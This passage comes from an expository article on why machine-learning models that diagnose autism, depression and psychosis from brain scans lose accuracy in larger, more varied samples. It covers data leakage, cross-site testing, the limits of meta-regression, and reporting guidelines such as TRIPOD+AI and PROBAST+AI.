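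In cross-validation within the training groups, models built on similar people did better than models built on varied people. On people left out of training, the models built on similar people did worse, and they got worse still as the researchers added more neighbouring groups. The patient explanation predicts this pattern of high accuracy in a uniform sample and poor accuracy elsewhere.

Accuracy fell more when the new people were less like the training group. A model trained on five groups and tested on the others was correct for about 68% of the people whose backgrounds were closest to the training set. Among the most distant people, it classified most as healthy and was correct only about half the time.

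In the second dataset, from the Healthy Brain Network, accuracy on new people instead rose with distance, from about 47% to 72%. With the same method, models for anxiety in that dataset behaved like those in the autism archive, while models for ADHD, though barely better than chance, behaved like the second dataset's autism models.

Spera, Retico and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of Altered Functional Connections in Male Children With Autism Spectrum Disorders*, selected more strictly from the autism archive. They kept 190 boys aged 6 to 13, all scanned with their eyes open, from the four sites with the most suitable scans. They trained a linear support vector machine on three sites and tested it on the fourth, then repeated this so that each site was the test site once. The mean AUC was 0.75, and they report that the groups became easier to separate as they tightened the selection criteria.

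If the scores follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.75 means an accuracy of about 68%. Abraham and colleagues got 66.8% at unseen sites using everyone in the archive, so restricting the study to a narrow group improved accuracy little or not at all. Spera and colleagues trained on far fewer people, which could hide a larger benefit. However, they could also have inflated their result by choosing whichever of four brain maps classified best. At three of the four sites, the autistic boys also had average IQs 9 to 17 points lower than the controls, so the model may have partly detected differences linked to IQ.

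For depression, Winter and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from more uniform groups. This is only weak evidence against the idea that small studies reported 80% because their patients were more alike, since the researchers may have narrowed the sample in the wrong way. Two people of the same age and sex with repeated episodes could still have different illnesses. Finding a uniform group that reached 80% would strongly support the patient explanation.

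Jentsch, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of diagnosing major depressive disorder*, took blood and urine markers that had predicted depression in their earlier work and modelled them again in a larger, more heterogeneous cohort. This is a sensible way to check whether a test would be useful in practice, but if accuracy changes in such a study, the design can't separate the effect of having more people from the effect of having different kinds of people. Repeating the analysis on a random subset of the new cohort, equal in size to the old sample, would hold the number of people constant.

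### Rerunning small studies and testing new patients

A reanalysis without leakage has to use the same data and change only the method. In the invented field, this lowers the average accuracy from 80% to 65% only if leakage caused the gap, because reanalysing the same data doesn't change how lucky the sample was or how uniform the patients were. The reanalysis also has to make every choice again inside the cross-validation, including the choice of algorithm. If it reuses the algorithm that did best in the original paper, some of the overfitting remains.

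The reanalysis that overturned Just and colleagues' study of suicidal thoughts was a test of this kind. But one study can't show how much leakage contributes across a field, and a reanalysis that overturns a result is more likely to attract attention than one that makes a small correction. The field still lacks a reanalysis of a representative set of published small studies, chosen without regard to their accuracy.

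Vieira and colleagues avoided leakage but used their own data. Their 60 results for first-episode psychosis averaged about 58%, well below what they expected from earlier studies. Leakage in the earlier studies could explain the difference, but so could lucky samples or patients who were easier to recognise. If the researchers had repeated their 60 analyses with features chosen using all participants, they would have learned how many points this form of leakage adds in data of this kind. This would have required only more computing time.

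Their tests at other sites are more informative. The neural network trained on regional volumes and thickness averaged 63% accuracy across the five sites when tested on people from the site where it was trained. The two best versions, from Chengdu and Santander, averaged 53% at the other sites. Luck can explain a fall from 70% to about 63%, because the two chosen sites were the best of five. It doesn't easily explain the remaining 10 points, which suggests that the sites differed in their patients or their scanners.

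To check whether site differences were responsible, Vieira and colleagues trained the same network on all the data and gave it each person's site as an extra input. The five site inputs ranked between 71st and 150th in importance out of 174. This is a weak check because four of the five sites had equal numbers of patients and controls, so a person's site was almost useless for predicting the diagnosis. The network would have given the site little weight even if the scanners had changed every image.

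A model can also be less accurate for patients at a different stage of illness from those it was trained on. Vieira and colleagues cite work by Pinaya and colleagues, whose model distinguished people with established schizophrenia from healthy people with 74% accuracy but was only 56% accurate for first-episode patients. The 74% figure might have been inflated, but long illness and medication change the brain, so the model may have learned signs that new patients don't yet have.

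If patient differences explain the lower accuracy, a model should lose more accuracy at other clinics than it would under the other explanations. In the invented field, 80% accuracy corresponds to a gap of 1.68 standard deviations between patients and controls, and 65% to a gap of 0.77. If the large cohort contains many kinds of patient and any two kinds share the same fraction of signs, Schnack and Kahn's formulas give a fraction of (0.77/1.68)² = 0.21. For a model trained at one clinic, the gap on patients of another kind would then be 0.21 × 1.68 = 0.35, which means 57% accuracy.

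Under the other two explanations, the model would be up to 65% accurate at other clinics. The difference of 8 points is hard to detect with a few dozen outside patients, and a new scanner alone could cause it. The predictions differ much more for new patients from the original clinic, at 80% and 65%. With 100 such patients, the standard error is 4 to 5 points, so the two predictions are more than three standard errors apart.

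Very few researchers run this version of the test, perhaps because they care more about whether a model works elsewhere. The test can also mislead if a clinic scans its patients and controls on different machines. A model that recognises only the scanner will then be highly accurate, which will look like evidence that the patients are uniform. To avoid this, the clinic has to scan both groups on the same machine.

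### Regression across studies

A reviewer can also use regression to compare published studies without collecting new data. The reviewer records each study's accuracy, sample size, validation method and other characteristics, then estimates how accuracy changes with each characteristic while holding the others constant. Crowley and colleagues used this approach to link poor reporting to higher accuracy.

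If leakage explains the decline, a regression should show accuracy falling steeply with sample size among studies that selected features using the full dataset, but hardly at all among those that used nested cross-validation. If selective publication or patient differences explain it, accuracy should fall in both groups.

The method works badly when sample size varies with other characteristics. Suppose a reviewer has 40 studies from the invented field. The 20 small studies each used one clinic, the 20 large ones each pooled many, and accuracy is 15 points lower in the large studies. No regression can divide those 15 points between sample size and number of clinics, because both variables split the studies into the same two groups.

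If two of the small studies used many clinics and two of the large ones used only one, the regression can estimate the effect of sample size, but the estimate will depend mainly on those four studies. If the results scatter by 7 points around the regression's predictions, the estimate will have a margin of error of about 7 points in each direction, compared with about 4 if sample size were the only characteristic in the regression.

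Several other characteristics tend to change with sample size:

- **Year.** In psychosis research, samples grew over the same years in which teams changed their methods and reported accuracy fell.
- **Region.** In the cough studies that Sahoo and colleagues pooled, region and sample size overlapped, and the meta-regressions tested each characteristic separately.
- **Validation method.** The small and large depression studies that Chen and colleagues pooled tended to use different kinds of cross-validation.
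- **Test-set size.** A small study that uses cross-validation tests everybody. A study of 500 people that holds out 100 for testing has the chance error of a study of 100, although a regression on total sample size treats it as more precise.

There are usually too few studies to control for every difference between them. *Towards a brain‐based predictome of mental illness* lists 13 characteristics that should match before anyone compares two studies' accuracies, including age, medication, symptom scores, scanner settings and scan length. A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten studies for each characteristic in a regression, so controlling for all 13 would take 130 studies. Vabalas and colleagues' autism survey had 55. Some characteristics can't be controlled for at all. Varoquaux cites a finding that almost every functional MRI publication processes and analyses its data in a unique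 way, so there are nearly as many methods as studies.

Controlling for a characteristic can also hide the effect the reviewer wants to measure. Pooling clinics is one way a large sample becomes more varied. If patient differences explain the lower accuracy, a regression that controls for the number of clinics will remove much of the link between sample size and accuracy. The reviewer may then conclude that sample size doesn't matter, when the regression has only adjusted for the reason it does. Controlling for validation method creates the same problem if leakage is the cause.

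Published averages are also a poor measure of how much patients vary. Two studies can report the same mean symptom score even if one recruited only moderately ill patients and the other recruited a mix of mild and severe cases. The regression needs the standard deviation of the scores, and preferably each patient's score.

*Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response* pooled studies that used brain scans to predict which patients with depression would improve with treatment. A Deeks test showed lower accuracy in larger studies. The reviewers suggested that publication bias or more varied patients might explain this, but concluded that their tests could not distinguish between the two.

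They also searched the grey literature, which is work outside the usual journals such as theses and conference papers, and found no sign that positive results were more likely to reach journals. This makes publication bias somewhat less likely. But the search can't find models that a team tried, abandoned and never wrote up.

### What a paper has to disclose

Most of these tests depend on details that only the original team knows. The table lists the main ones.

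| What the paper should provide | What it allows others to do |
|---|---|
| Number of people in the training and test sets, and records per person | Calculate the chance error |
| Correct and incorrect diagnoses among patients and among controls | Compare studies with different shares of patients |
| Every step that used data from the test people, and every model tried | Separate studies with leakage from studies without it |
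| Data and code | Rerun the analysis without leakage |
| The trained model | Test it on new patients |
| Spread of symptom scores, length of illness and medication | Compare how varied the patients are |
| Patients and controls by site and scanner | Check whether a model could have recognised the scanner |
| Identity codes of participants from public archives | Find people who appear in several studies |
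| A dated registration with the planned analysis | Find unpublished studies and changed plans |

Recent reporting guidelines cover much of this list. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Authors who follow it report how they divided the data, how many people they used to build, tune and test the model, and whether others can obtain the protocol, data and code. STARD-AI (2025) extends an older checklist for diagnostic tests to those that use AI. The older checklist already covered how a team recruited participants, how severe the disease was among the patients, and how many people in each group the test classified correctly.

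PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, helps people who judge such papers rate the risk of bias, using questions about the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis. A paper can describe a leak clearly, so good reporting doesn't guarantee good methods, but it lets a reviewer classify the study without guessing.

A regression can't control for a study characteristic that the papers leave out, and vague descriptions are common. When Sahoo and colleagues assessed 14 studies of cough recordings for risk of bias, they rated the method for establishing who had tuberculosis as "unclear" in 13.

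Authors also need to describe the people they excluded. Head movement distorts functional MRI, so teams usually drop participants who moved too much. Nebel, Lidstone and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for motion in resting-state fMRI*, warn that these exclusions can change the clinical make-up of an autism sample, so the sample may no longer represent the population. Two teams that recruit similar children under the same published criteria but set different limits on movement may therefore analyse different kinds of patient.

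The guidelines can improve new studies, but most of the small studies in the autism, schizophrenia and depression surveys came out before 2020. To reanalyse those without leakage, researchers need the original scans, which the teams may no longer have or may lack the participants' consent to share.
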